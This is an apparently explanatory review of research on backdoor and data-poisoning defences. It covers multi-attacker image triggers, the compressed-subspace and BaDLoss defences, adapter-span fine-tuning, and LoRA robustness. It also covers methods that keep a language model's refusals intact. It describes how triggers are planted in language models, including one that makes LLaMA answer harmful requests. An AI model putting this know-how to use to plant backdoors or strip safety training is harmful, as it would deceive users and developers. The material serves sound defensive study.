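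Each attacker has their own trigger and target label. To make a trigger, the attacker selects each pixel with probability ε and replaces the selected pixels with random colours. The attacker uses the same pixels and colours in all of their triggered pictures. These triggers are much larger than a corner patch, and at ε = 0.55 they cover more than half of the picture.

The table compares one attacker with 100. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

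| Dataset | Attack success, 1 attacker | Attack success, 100 attackers (average) | Recovered accuracy, 1 attacker | Recovered accuracy, 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 27.5% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| SVHN | 98.1% | 12.3% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| STL-10 | 100% | 12.6% | 10.9% | 10.0% |

Datta and Shadbolt call the fall in attack success the backfiring effect and describe it as a natural defence. But recovered accuracy was near 10% in both cases, which is what random guessing gives with ten classes, so the trigger still disrupted classification.

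Success rates can also differ widely between attackers, so an average near 10% does not mean that each trigger produces random labels. In one test with five attackers and ε = 0.95, the individual rates were 75.9%, 18.6%, 0.2%, 61.7% and 0%, so two of the attackers had a fairly reliable backdoor.

Datta and Shadbolt give two theoretical reasons for the effect. First, the triggers become random noise as the number of attackers grows, so the labels become random too. This doesn't follow, because a single attacker's trigger is also random noise and the network learns it well. Second, a network has room for only a few backdoors. But the effect appeared in networks with 15,722 to about 129 million parameters, and the average success rate was below 40% with only five attackers.

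Conflict between similar triggers explains more. At ε = 0.55, two random triggers cover the same pixel in about 30% of positions, and both make a picture look noisy. The network can learn that noise means a certain label if all the noisy pictures have that label, but it has no simple rule to learn if their labels vary widely. With ε = 0.55 and five attackers with different targets, attack success averaged 6.6%. When all five chose the same target, it was between 89% and 98%, and with 100 attackers sharing a target it was 99.8%.

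A test with triggers designed to be as different as possible might have settled the question, but the network seems to have barely learned them. Even when all five attackers shared a target, each succeeded only 14–15% of the time at ε = 0.55. When their targets differed, recovered accuracy was 56–60% without any defence.

### Several backdoors that work at once

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that attacks with different kinds of triggers did not generally interfere with one another. They put seven attacks into a CIFAR-10 training set and six into a traffic-sign training set, and trained a ResNet-50 on each. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the traffic-sign images. The table gives each attack's success rate alone and with the others present.

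| Attack | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | Traffic signs, alone | Traffic signs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 92.9% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Single pixel | 67.1% | 35.0% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Blended random noise | 99.99% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Blended dimple pattern | 99.9% | 96.7% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Sinusoidal | 18.9% | 45.4% | 57.0% | 49.4% |
| Narcissus | 75.6% | 99.9% | not tested | not tested |
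| Frequency (a pattern of fine detail) | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Average | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the single-pixel attack was about half as effective alongside the other attacks, but on traffic signs it worked only when the others were present.

Shared targets cannot explain these results. Alex and colleagues also poisoned ImageNet with five attacks, drawing each target at random from 1,000 classes, so the chance that any two attacks shared a target was about 1%. The attacks succeeded 88.6% of the time on average, although the attackers had poisoned only 0.28% of the images.

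Alex and colleagues do not discuss the backfiring effect, but differences between the two set-ups may explain why the results differ. A corner patch, faint stripes and a dimple pattern look different from one another, and a network can learn a separate rule for each, whereas random-pixel triggers all look like noise. The newer tests also used at most seven attacks, while the older ones had up to 100 attackers. So a defender who doesn't know which triggers the attackers have chosen cannot count on them to interfere with one another.

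Defences designed for a single backdoor also fail against several at once. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a class whose reconstructed trigger is much smaller than the median. If attackers have targeted many classes, the median is small too and no class stands out. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse did not weaken any of the seven attacks. Of the existing defences that preserved clean accuracy, the best on CIFAR-10 was spectral signatures, which removes training examples that cause unusual activity inside the network. Attacks still succeeded 46.4% of the time on average, and three succeeded more than 90% of the time.

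The researchers' own defence, BaDLoss, records the loss on every training example during a short training run and compares the loss curves with those of 250 trusted examples. It discards the 40% of examples whose curves differ most and trains a new network on the rest. On CIFAR-10, average attack success fell to 8.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. On traffic signs, the filter discarded 52.5% of the clean examples in the smallest classes and 25.5% in the largest.

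*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026) likewise treats several triggers in one model as harder to detect and remove than a single trigger. Its defence also uses a subspace, but one made of patterns in the network's activity rather than weight settings.

### One weight setting per contributor

The compressed subspace of Datta and Shadbolt takes the spoiling of triggers as its starting point and aims to recover the true labels. It works as follows:

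1. Make one copy of an untrained network for each contributor, all with the same starting weights.
2. For each contributor i, collect everyone's data except i's.
3. Train all the copies in parallel, copy i on the set that leaves out contributor i. Add a penalty to the loss that grows as a copy moves away from the others.
4. To classify a picture, use the network at the centre of the copies. Alternatively, draw 1,000 random mixtures of the copies and combine their predictions.

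For copy wᵢ, the training loss is

(error of wᵢ on everyone else's data) + β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ d(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other N − 1 copies, d measures the distance between two copies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Datta and Shadbolt used β = 0.05 and trained for 5,000 epochs.

The copies are the corners of a simplex, as in the method of Wortsman and colleagues. However, that method starts the corners at different random points, pushes them apart, and trains on mixtures of them so that the whole simplex has low loss. Datta and Shadbolt tried training on mixtures, but the loss did not converge when the corners learned from different data. They train only the corners instead, so nothing in the training directly lowers the loss between them.

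The region between the corners may still have low loss because the corners stay close together. In a run with three copies, the largest cosine distance between any two was about 0.04, or an angle of about 16 degrees. The copies' distance from the starting point reached about 0.35. The researchers report accuracy at the centre and at sampled points, but not the loss along the lines between the corners.

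### Who sees which trigger

Suppose every contributor is an attacker with their own trigger. With two contributors, each copy learns from one attacker's data, and with three, each copy learns from two attackers' data.

| Contributors | Copy | Learns from | Trigger it never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | w_A | B | A's |
| Two | w_B | A | B's |
| Three | w_A | B and C | A's |
| Three | w_B | A and C | B's |
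| Three | w_C | A and B | C's |

With N contributors, each trigger reaches all the copies but one. In the toy network, a single weight carries the trigger signal to the output. Suppose this weight is 5 in every copy that has seen A's trigger and 0 in w_A. Its value at the centre is the average over the copies, which is 2.5 with two contributors, 3.3 with three and 4.5 with ten. Averaging therefore halves the backdoor weight when there are two contributors but reduces it by only a tenth when there are ten.

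The penalty makes matters worse in this toy example. The data for w_A contain no picture with A's trigger, so training on them does nothing to keep the trigger weight at 0. The penalty pulls that weight towards 5, its value in the other copies. With enough training, w_A would acquire a backdoor even though its data never included the trigger. Datta and Shadbolt warn of a similar risk, that training can skew one copy towards another's backdoor even when that backdoor is absent from its own data.

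The triggers could still protect the centre by spoiling one another. With ten contributors, each copy learns from nine conflicting triggers and may never acquire a working backdoor. With two, each copy learns from a single attacker, which makes a backdoor easiest to plant. As the number of contributors grows, leaving one out therefore helps less and spoiling helps more.

Neither effect helps much when only one of several contributors is an attacker. If A is the only attacker out of three, w_A learns from clean data, but w_B and w_C both learn A's trigger with nothing to conflict with it. Datta and Shadbolt did not test this case, although a single attacker is the usual assumption in work on backdoors.

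### Two points of notation

The algorithm as printed adds cos(θᵢ, θⱼ) to the loss, where θᵢ and θⱼ are two copies. Here cos must mean the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, because training should minimise the distance between the copies, according to the surrounding text. Minimising the ordinary cosine would push them apart.

A mixture of N copies is Σ αᵢwᵢ, where each mixing weight αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the αᵢ add up to at most N. The limit on the sum has no effect, since N numbers no larger than 1 cannot exceed it. Unlike in a simplex, the mixing weights do not have to add up to 1, so three copies with a weight of 0.5 each give 1.5 times their average.

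Because the copies point in nearly the same direction, mixtures drawn this way differ mainly in scale. In a network with ReLU activations and no biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every predicted label unchanged, so many of the 1,000 samples would be near duplicates. With biases, the labels can change, but for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Dividing each αᵢ by the sum of all the αᵢ would give a proper weighted average.

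### The theorem

Datta and Shadbolt also offer a theorem. It states that a triggered input will tend to get its true label more often from a mixture drawn from a compressed low-loss subspace. Their proof sketch uses a model with one weight, which predicts w·x for an input x. There are two copies, w₁ and w₂, and the loss of w₁ is

(w₁x − y) + (w₁ − w₂)²,

where y is the attacker's label, written as a number. They assume that training brings this loss to zero, and solve for w₁:

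w₁ = [2w₂ − x ± √(x² − 4xw₂ + 4y)] / 2.

The printed formula has 2xw₂ under the root where it should have 4xw₂. With x = 1, w₂ = 1 and y = 2, the correct formula gives w₁ = 1.618 and zero loss, while the printed one gives w₁ = 1.823 and a loss of 0.5. This error is easy to fix, but the argument has more serious problems.

The prediction term w₁x − y is a signed difference, not a true loss. At w₁ = 1.618, the prediction is 1.618 and the label is 2, so the term is −0.382, and the total loss is zero only because the penalty is 0.382. Training would not stop there, since w₁ = 0.5 gives a lower loss of −1.25 with a worse prediction. With a squared error, training would settle at w₁ = 1.5, halfway between the value that fits the label and the other copy.

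The same fault invalidates the final step. Datta and Shadbolt subtract the true label and the attacker's label separately from the mixture's output, and conclude that the true label fits better because its difference is smaller. The output appears in both differences and cancels, so the comparison reduces to the claim that the true label is a larger number than the attacker's label. This has nothing to do with the weights, and class numbers are arbitrary.

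The proof also assumes a different training procedure from the algorithm's. It assumes that w₁ has learned from attacker 1's poison and so gives attacker 1's label when trigger 1 appears, whereas the algorithm trains w₁ on data from everyone except contributor 1. The theorem's conclusion conflicts with the proof's assumption. As the mixing weight of w₁ approaches 1, the mixture approaches w₁, which by assumption gives attacker 1's label, but the proof concludes that the mixture should give the true label.

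If w₁ has instead been trained as the algorithm specifies, moving towards w₁ should help on pictures with trigger 1, because w₁ was not trained on any pictures with that trigger. But this benefit comes from leaving out the attacker's data, not from the penalty, so the case for the defence depends on the experiments.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main tests used a small convolutional network with 15,722 parameters. The defender supplied 10% of the data and the attackers supplied the rest in equal parts, with p and ε both at 0.4. In total, 36% of the joint training set carried a trigger. Each attacker picked a target label at random.

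The comparison includes two simpler defences that Datta and Shadbolt devised alongside the subspace. In agent indexing, the defender trains a separate network for each contributor on everyone else's data, then uses that network on any pictures the contributor later submits. In agent augmentation, the defender adds triggers from 200 imaginary attackers to their own data to make the real triggers less effective. Backdoor adversarial training also adds the defender's own triggers, but leaves the correct labels on the pictures.

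| Defence | Recovered accuracy, 2 attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers | Attack success, 2 attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| Data augmentation (pastes parts of pictures into others) | 4.7% | 52.6% | 44.0% | 12.8% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| Backdoor adversarial training | 37.5% | 41.5% | 8.5% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
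| Spectral signatures | 9.3% | 10.6% | 10.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| Activation clustering (removes examples that form a separate group inside the network) | 43.0% | 45.0% | 44.8% | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 8.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Ensemble from a path between networks | 9.0% | 10.0% | 32.0% | 0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Agent augmentation | 24.5% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
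| Agent indexing | 32.0% | 49.5% | 55.8% | 5.5% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Compressed subspace | 48.5% | 55.0% | 62.9% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 10.1% |

The subspace had the highest recovered accuracy for every number of attackers. It beat the next best method, which was different each time, by 5.5 points with two attackers, 2.4 with five and 7.1 with ten. With two attackers, the next best method was activation clustering, which does not require knowing which contributor supplied which data.

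The lead is also uncertain because Datta and Shadbolt used one fixed random seed for nearly everything. The ranges beside their averages seem to show variation between attackers, not between repeated runs. For example, they report attack success against the ensemble of separate networks as 50 ± 50 with two attackers, 20 ± 40 with five and 10 ± 30 with ten. These figures would result if exactly one attacker always succeeded and the rest always failed, which suggests that the ensemble gave every triggered picture the same label.

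Recovered accuracy rose with the number of attackers for both the subspace and agent indexing. One reason may be more spoiling, and another may be that each copy learns from more data. When one of two attackers is left out, the remaining contributions make up 45% of the joint set, compared with 81% when one of ten is left out.

Datta and Shadbolt had expected agent indexing to be the upper limit, since it picks the one network that has never seen the trigger in question. They credit the subspace's better result to the variety of the networks in the ensemble. Training time may also have contributed, since they trained their ordinary networks for about 30 epochs and the subspace for 5,000.

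The centre and an ensemble of 1,000 mixtures had similar recovered accuracy at the end of training, so a defender could store only the centre. This weakens the explanation based on variety, because the centre is a single network. The best mixtures had recovered accuracy at least 10 points higher, but a defender would need triggered pictures with known true labels to identify them.

### Changing one part at a time

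Datta and Shadbolt changed four parts of the method in turn, and recovered accuracy fell each time.

| Version | 2 attackers | 5 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.5% | 55.0% | 62.9% |
| Each copy starts from different random weights | 20.8% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Each copy learns only from its own contributor's data | 34.1% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Copies train one after another | 32.5% | 35.4% | 44.0% |
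| The penalty pushes the copies apart | 36.3% | 15.1% | 14.7% |

If the copies of the network don't start from the same weights, the method is barely better than no defence when there are five or ten attackers. Averaging separately trained networks normally gives a useless network, and a weak penalty may not be enough to bring distant copies into the same low-loss basin. Pushing the copies apart does as much damage as starting them from different weights when there are five or ten attackers, but less when there are two.

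The version that trains each copy on its own contributor's data matches the theorem's premise, but it recovered 14 to 19 points less than the full method. The experiment therefore supports the algorithm more than the theorem's explanation of it. When the copies train one after another, the first is fixed, and the later ones must fit their data while staying close to the first. The researchers suggest that the later copies either fail to get close to the first or pick up its backdoors.

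The list lacks a version with no penalty. Copies with a shared start and mostly the same data might stay close enough without one, particularly with ten contributors, where each copy learns from nine contributions and any two copies share eight of them. The experiments therefore do not separate the benefit of compression from that of a shared start and averaging.

### Other settings, and doubts about the measurements

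The researchers also varied the attack strength by setting p and ε to the same value, from 0.1 to 1. The table shows the recovered accuracy.

| p and ε | Compressed subspace | Agent indexing | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 53.2% |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.1% |
| 0.4 | 49.8% | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| 0.8 | 43.7% | 44.9% | 34.4% |
| 1.0 | 46.1% | 37.2% | 32.2% |

Activation clustering did better than the subspace against the weakest attack, and agent indexing did slightly better at ε = 0.8. The 46.1% in the last row is puzzling. At ε = 1 the trigger replaces every pixel, so all of an attacker's triggered pictures are identical and no network could label more than about 10% of them correctly. The figure must come from a different test, perhaps one with weaker triggers than those in training, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

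The reported accuracy of the basic network is also hard to believe. Datta and Shadbolt report 92–93% validation accuracy for the network, which has 15,722 parameters. Peng and colleagues reached 93.1% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, which has about 700 times as many. The validation data came from the joint set, so they included poisoned pictures with the attackers' labels. Even if the network matched all of those labels, it would need about 88% accuracy on the remaining pictures, more than the VGG networks of Zhao and colleagues achieved.

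Datta and Shadbolt name clean accuracy as one of three measures that a defender should care about, but they report only attack success and recovered accuracy for the defended networks. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the subspace reduces ordinary performance, or how close its 62.9% is to the best accuracy such a small network could reach on clean images.

Three further tests used the SVHN house-number dataset, a ResNet-50 in place of the small network, and images given the texture of paintings. The results appear only in plots, without exact numbers. The subspace gave high recovered accuracy and low attack success in all three tests, though other defences sometimes did slightly better.

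Datta and Shadbolt presented the method at a 2022 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. Their paper *Interpolating Compressed Parameter Subspaces*, from the same year, extends the idea by using a compressed subspace to find suitable weights for several kinds of change between training and test data, including backdoors, rotated images and new tasks.

### Records, cost and disguised attackers

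To train the subspace, the defender must know who supplied each training example. Agent indexing also requires the defender to know who submits each picture after training. Companies that pool their data could record who supplied each example. For text or pictures from the open web, the defender would have to treat each website or account as a contributor.

The compute and memory required grow with the number of contributors. With N contributors, the defender trains N copies in every epoch, each on all but one of the contributions, which amounts to N − 1 passes over the contributed data. Three contributors and 5,000 epochs require 10,000 passes, compared with about 30 for an ordinary network. With 100 contributors, the defender would need 100 copies in memory and 99 passes per epoch. A defender could sort the contributors into a few groups and train one copy per group, but Datta and Shadbolt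 did not test this.

An attacker who poses as two contributors, A and B, can get around the design by using the same trigger and target label in both sets of data. The copy w_A is trained without A's data but learns the backdoor from B's, and w_B learns it from A's. Every copy therefore has the backdoor. In the toy network, the trigger weight is 5 in every copy and at the centre. The two contributions don't interfere with each other because they teach the same rule. Grouping contributors would not help if the attacker had accounts in two groups.

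The earlier experiments with shared targets closely resemble this attack. With no defence, five attackers who agreed on a target label but used different triggers succeeded 89–98% of the time. Backdoor adversarial training reduced their average success rate to 27.4%, and Datta and Shadbolt concluded that such cooperation is easy to defend against. They did not test shared targets with the compressed subspace, because every attacker in those experiments chose a target label at random.

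## Restricting fine-tuning to the span of trusted adapters

Companies often fine-tune language models on data they cannot fully check, such as customer chats or web text. *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express* (Polly, 2026) proposes limiting in advance what such data can teach, by letting training move the model only along directions that a pool of trusted adapters already uses. If a poisoned rule needs some other direction, the model cannot learn it, however many poisoned examples the data contain. Filters and penalties on the size of the update, by contrast, make a successful attack harder but not impossible.

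### Low-rank adapters

The add-ons are low-rank adapters (LoRA), the standard cheap way to fine-tune a language model. The method leaves the original weights of a layer, W, unchanged and trains two small tables, A and B. The layer then uses

W + B·A.

A has r rows, where r is the rank, and one column for each input of the layer. B has one row for each output and r columns. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, W has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 16,384 numbers each, so training adjusts 32,768 numbers, about 3% as many as W has. A reduces the 1,024 inputs to 16 numbers, and B turns those into a correction for each of the 1,024 outputs. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. After training, the owner can add B·A to W, and the finished model runs as fast as before.

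Even a rank-1 adapter can implement a backdoor, so limiting an adapter's size does not by itself make it safe. Suppose one of the layer's inputs is a signal s that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Let A be a single row with a 1 in the position of s and zeros elsewhere, and let B be a single column of corrections that favour the attacker's answer. This adapter has only 2,048 numbers, and it changes the layer's output only when the trigger is present.

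### A slice built from trusted adapters

Polly collected 196 public LoRA adapters for flan-t5-large, a mid-sized language model from Google. Each adapter is a list of numbers and so a point in parameter space. The affine span of the pool contains every point one can reach by adding the adapters together with weights that sum to 1, where negative weights are allowed. One can write such a flat slice as

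adapter = μ + U·z,

where μ is a point in the slice, such as the average adapter, each column of U is a direction, and z is a list of coordinates. Fine-tuning changes only z. The formula has the same form as the random slices used to measure intrinsic dimension, but here the directions come from earlier honest training. Polly's learner has 128 coordinates for the whole model, whereas an ordinary rank-16 adapter has 256 times as many for a single layer of the size above.

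So few coordinates can be enough because the adapters have much in common. Polly found that the part of an adapter that affects its behaviour lies in a low-dimensional subspace shared across the pool. Between 30% and 38% of an adapter's norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights, was redundant on the tasks tested. The redundant part could still be harmful, since a dormant backdoor would also look redundant on ordinary tasks, so leaving redundant directions out of the slice may help the defence.

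The toy network has an extra weight c that carries the trigger signal to the output. If every trusted adapter leaves c at 0, then c is 0 at every point of their span. Poisoned examples still produce a gradient that would raise c, but training cannot follow it because no coordinate in z changes c. The loss on those examples therefore stays high.

The protection weakens if even one honest adapter uses the signal. Suppose the pool has three adapters, with c equal to 0, 0 and 1. Weights of −2, −2 and 5 sum to 1 and give c = 5, the full-strength backdoor. A simplex would have kept c between 0 and 1 because it allows only non-negative weights, but an affine span also allows negative ones. Polly notes more generally that the span can contain far extrapolations and combinations unlike any single adapter. The experiments therefore support the defence against the attacks tested, but do not prove that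 every harmful behaviour is out of reach.

### Results with clean and corrupted data

Polly compared the 128-coordinate learner with ordinary LoRA, using the same data and number of training steps for both. The two did equally well on clean classification data. Polly then inverted labels in the training data, for example by marking positive reviews as negative. Ordinary LoRA's exact match, the share of answers identical to the correct one, fell to between 3% and 26%. The 128-coordinate learner scored between 62% and 96% on tasks that the pool covers.

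A score of 3% means that LoRA learned the inverted rule well. The constrained learner probably resisted because the pool's adapters come from tasks with correct labels, so their shared directions lead towards correct answers. Part of the gap may also exist because Flan-t5 models were already trained on a wide range of standard language tasks, so a learner that barely changed would keep a good score even when the labels are wrong. Matching LoRA on clean data is therefore strong evidence of learning only where the model did the task badly before fine-tuning.

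The constrained learner's training loss was also about 120 times as high on corrupted data as on clean data, so a high loss can warn of corruption. Ordinary LoRA can fit both kinds of data, so its loss is a less reliable warning.

A high loss is the clearest signal of poisoning when most of the data are bad. Suppose the loss is 0.01 on a clean example and 1.2 on a corrupted one. If 1% of the examples are corrupted, the average loss is 0.022, roughly double the clean value. If 0.1% are corrupted, it is 0.011, which a defender would hardly notice. Checking each example's loss separately would work better, and Alex and colleagues' filter does something similar with loss curves. A high loss can also come from an honest task that differs from everything in the pool, so it is a reason to inspect the data but does not prove an attack.

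### An attacker who optimises inside the span

Polly also tested an attacker who knows about the restriction and searches within the 128 coordinates for a backdoor. On a task where the target behaviour was unlike anything in the pool, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 100% against ordinary LoRA. On another task, where the target behaviour was common in the pool, it succeeded 85% of the time.

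A backdoor has to recognise the trigger and produce the attacker's answer. If many of the trusted adapters come from yes-or-no tasks, the span contains strong directions towards the answer "yes", and an attacker who wants "yes" needs only a combination that switches them on when the trigger appears. An attacker who wants an answer that no trusted adapter gives must build both parts from extrapolations. This would explain the gap between 8% and 85%, but it rests on two tasks. Polly says that they suggest but do not establish a boundary set by the distance between the target and the pool's directions. A convincing test would try many targets at different distances from the same pool.

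If the explanation is right, the worse result may be more relevant for classifiers. Attackers often want a classifier to give an ordinary answer to the wrong input, such as "not spam" for a spam message, and a pool of adapters broad enough to be useful will usually include some that produce ordinary answers.

### Coverage and trust

Restricted fine-tuning does worse than unconstrained fine-tuning on tasks that the pool of trusted adapters covers poorly, because the directions needed to learn the task may lie outside the span. Adding adapters extends the coverage but also gives an attacker more directions to use. A defender who knows the tasks in advance could build a narrow pool for them.

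The defence also depends on every adapter in the pool being free of backdoors. If one of the 196 had c = 5 in the toy network and the rest had c = 0, the backdoor would lie in the affine span at full strength. Slightly poisoned fine-tuning data might then be enough to steer z towards it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in adapters. It also describes public hubs with hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, which people merge into their models after little more than a quick check. Public availability is therefore no reason to trust an adapter, and a company would do better to build the pool from adapters it trained on its own checked data.

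The base model must be as trustworthy as the adapters, because restricting the update does not remove a backdoor that is already in W. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) warns that methods which update only a few parameters are vulnerable to such backdoors.

### Whether low rank protects by itself

A pool of trusted adapters is hard to assemble, so it matters whether training in only a few directions gives some protection by itself. The evidence is mixed and varies with the kind of poisoning.

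*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin et al., 2022) found that language models trained on a poisoned dataset learn the main task first and the trigger later. A defender who stops the model before it learns the trigger can keep most of the accuracy and avoid the backdoor. The paper tested three ways of doing this on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification: training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate, and reducing the model's capacity to change.

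Ordinary LoRA did not reduce the capacity enough to defend well. Each layer has its own low-rank update, and over many layers the total is still large. Zhu and colleagues therefore generated all the trainable numbers, V, from one narrow bottleneck:

V = M·h,

where h is a list of as few as one number. (The full version has an activation function and further trained layers before M.) They tested this on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels, where the attacker had inserted meaningless words as the trigger. Using a fine-tuning method that adds small extra layers to the model, they narrowed the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4. Attack success fell from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

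The bottleneck does not confine V to a low-dimensional slice, because training also changes M, which has a separate row for every entry of V. Even if h is the single number 0.5, training can make any entry of V equal to 3 by setting the matching entry of M to 6. Training can therefore still reach every V, including one with a backdoor. The protection must come from how the narrow bottleneck changes the course of training, which fits the finding that fewer epochs and a lower learning rate have a similar effect. Polly's method keeps the directions fixed, so longer training does not enlarge the set of reachable models.

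Larger changes to the text got past the restrictions more often. The table gives results on SST-2 for four kinds of trigger. The second column shows the lowest attack success among four existing defences that filter out suspicious words or examples.

| Trigger | Best filter: attack success | Restricted training: attack success | Restricted training: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless words | 10.2% | 7.9% | 94.2% |
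| Fixed sentence structure | 86.3% | 42.1% | 92.0% |
| Added sentence | 87.6% | 42.2% | 92.8% |
| Biblical style | 80.5% | 42.2% | 91.8% |

The figures for restricted training come from different methods. The added-sentence result used a bottleneck of one number, and the biblical-style result used a very low learning rate. With the bottleneck, the biblical-style trigger still worked at least 58.8% of the time. The defence also weakened with more poison. With the same bottleneck, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 20% increased attack success for the sentence-structure trigger from 42% to 66%.

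The same restriction can suppress rare but legitimate data, because it favours common patterns over rare ones, whether the rare ones are poisoned or not. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film-review examples with 464 examples from a news-classification task. When they narrowed the bottleneck from 32 dimensions to one, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.2% on the reviews and from 95.4% to 71.2% on the news.

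In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested backdoors separately from untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker flips the labels of random examples to make the model worse in general. They fine-tuned BERT-large, another language model used for classification, on six tasks with two labels each. For the backdoor, they added a short string of punctuation to some training texts and gave those texts label 1. LoRA resisted this attack better than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30% on some. It did worse than full fine-tuning under random label flips, and the gap widened as the poisoning rate increased. Raising LoRA's rank made it more robust to flipped labels but less robust to backdoors.

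Liang and colleagues base their explanation on how LoRA begins training. In full fine-tuning, a step on one example can affect how the layer responds to any input direction. In LoRA, the response passes through the matrix AᵀA, which lets through at most r directions, where r is the adapter's rank. With the usual starting values, a very wide layer responds in those directions at about a third of full strength. A rank-8 adapter on a layer with 1,024 inputs can therefore respond at first to only 8 of 1,024 directions, which leaves less room for a trigger. The analysis assumes that these conditions hold throughout training, but in practice A changes. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is why the size of the starting values hardly affected untargeted poisoning, contrary to their theory.

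LoRA had only a small advantage over full fine-tuning against backdoors in a generative model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on instructions of which 2% were poisoned, with a trigger meant to make the model answer requests it should refuse. Across three attacks, the backdoor worked 87–93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85–89% of the time after LoRA. In one of the additional tests on BERT, accuracy was 53% after LoRA and 51% after full fine-tuning, but both models gave the attacker's label to every example that truly had it and to nearly all the others.

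A newer paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), supports this. It taught a small language model to answer in German by training it on number sequences from another model. The small model picked up this trait with LoRA at every rank tested, from 1 to 64. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered more than the rank. When plain gradient descent replaced the adaptive optimiser AdamW, the adapter-trained model never answered in German when a prompt contained the trigger name.

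The direction of an update matters more than its size. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) added random noise to a backdoored adapter until its norm equalled that of a harmless one, and the backdoor still returned fully after one epoch of retraining. Randomly rotating the columns of B kept the norm the same but destroyed the alignment with the trigger, and the backdoor then took two epochs to return.

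This may explain why Polly's learner withstood inverted labels despite having far fewer trainable parameters than LoRA, while Liang and colleagues found that a lower rank made LoRA more vulnerable to random flips. Training can turn LoRA's few directions towards whatever lowers the loss, including the loss on wrong labels, whereas the span is fixed to directions learned from honest tasks. The two label attacks differ, though, and neither study tested the other's.

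### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

A related group of methods restricts updates to protect a language model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals, especially if the data include harmful requests with helpful answers. The damage appears without a trigger, so a defender can measure it with a public list of harmful requests. These methods aim to preserve a behaviour that the model had before fine-tuning, whereas backdoor removal aims to delete one that the defender cannot observe, often from a model whose original weights are already compromised.

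*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace. The defender runs harmful prompts through the model and records the inputs to each layer. GuardSpace uses these inputs to find the components of W that matter most for the refusals, freezes them, and builds the starting adapter from the components that matter least. It then adds a projection P in front of the adapter, so that the layer's update is B·A·P. P sends every recorded input to zero, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output on those prompts, however training changes A and B.

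For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and the recorded harmful prompts all give (1, 0). P then deletes the first number and keeps the second. A new harmful prompt that gives (0.6, 0.8) reaches the adapter as (0, 0.8), so the protection depends on how well the recorded prompts represent harmful prompts in general. The protection also needs input directions that harmful prompts don't use, because otherwise P would block every input.

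Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared GuardSpace with AsFT, an earlier method that adds a training penalty on updates along harmful directions. The average harmful score, where lower is better, was 3.6% for GuardSpace and 14.4% for AsFT. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 28.0% for GuardSpace and 26.0% for AsFT. Averaged over three tasks, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 2.4% and an accuracy of 69.8%, compared with 8.1% and 67.9% for AsFT.

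CSULoRA corrects an adapter after training. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, subtract the weights of the model before safety training from its weights afterwards, and take the main directions of the difference as a guide to safe updates. They split the adapter's update into a part that fits these directions at both the input and the output, two parts that fit on one side only, and a part that fits on neither. The method keeps the fully fitting part and shrinks each of the others by the factor

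1 / (1 + E/E₀),

where E is the part's energy (the sum of its squared entries) and E₀ is the energy of the fitting part plus 5% of the total. If the four energies are 1, 1, 1 and 7, E₀ is 1.5. The two half-fitting parts keep 60% of their size, and the large outside part keeps 18%.

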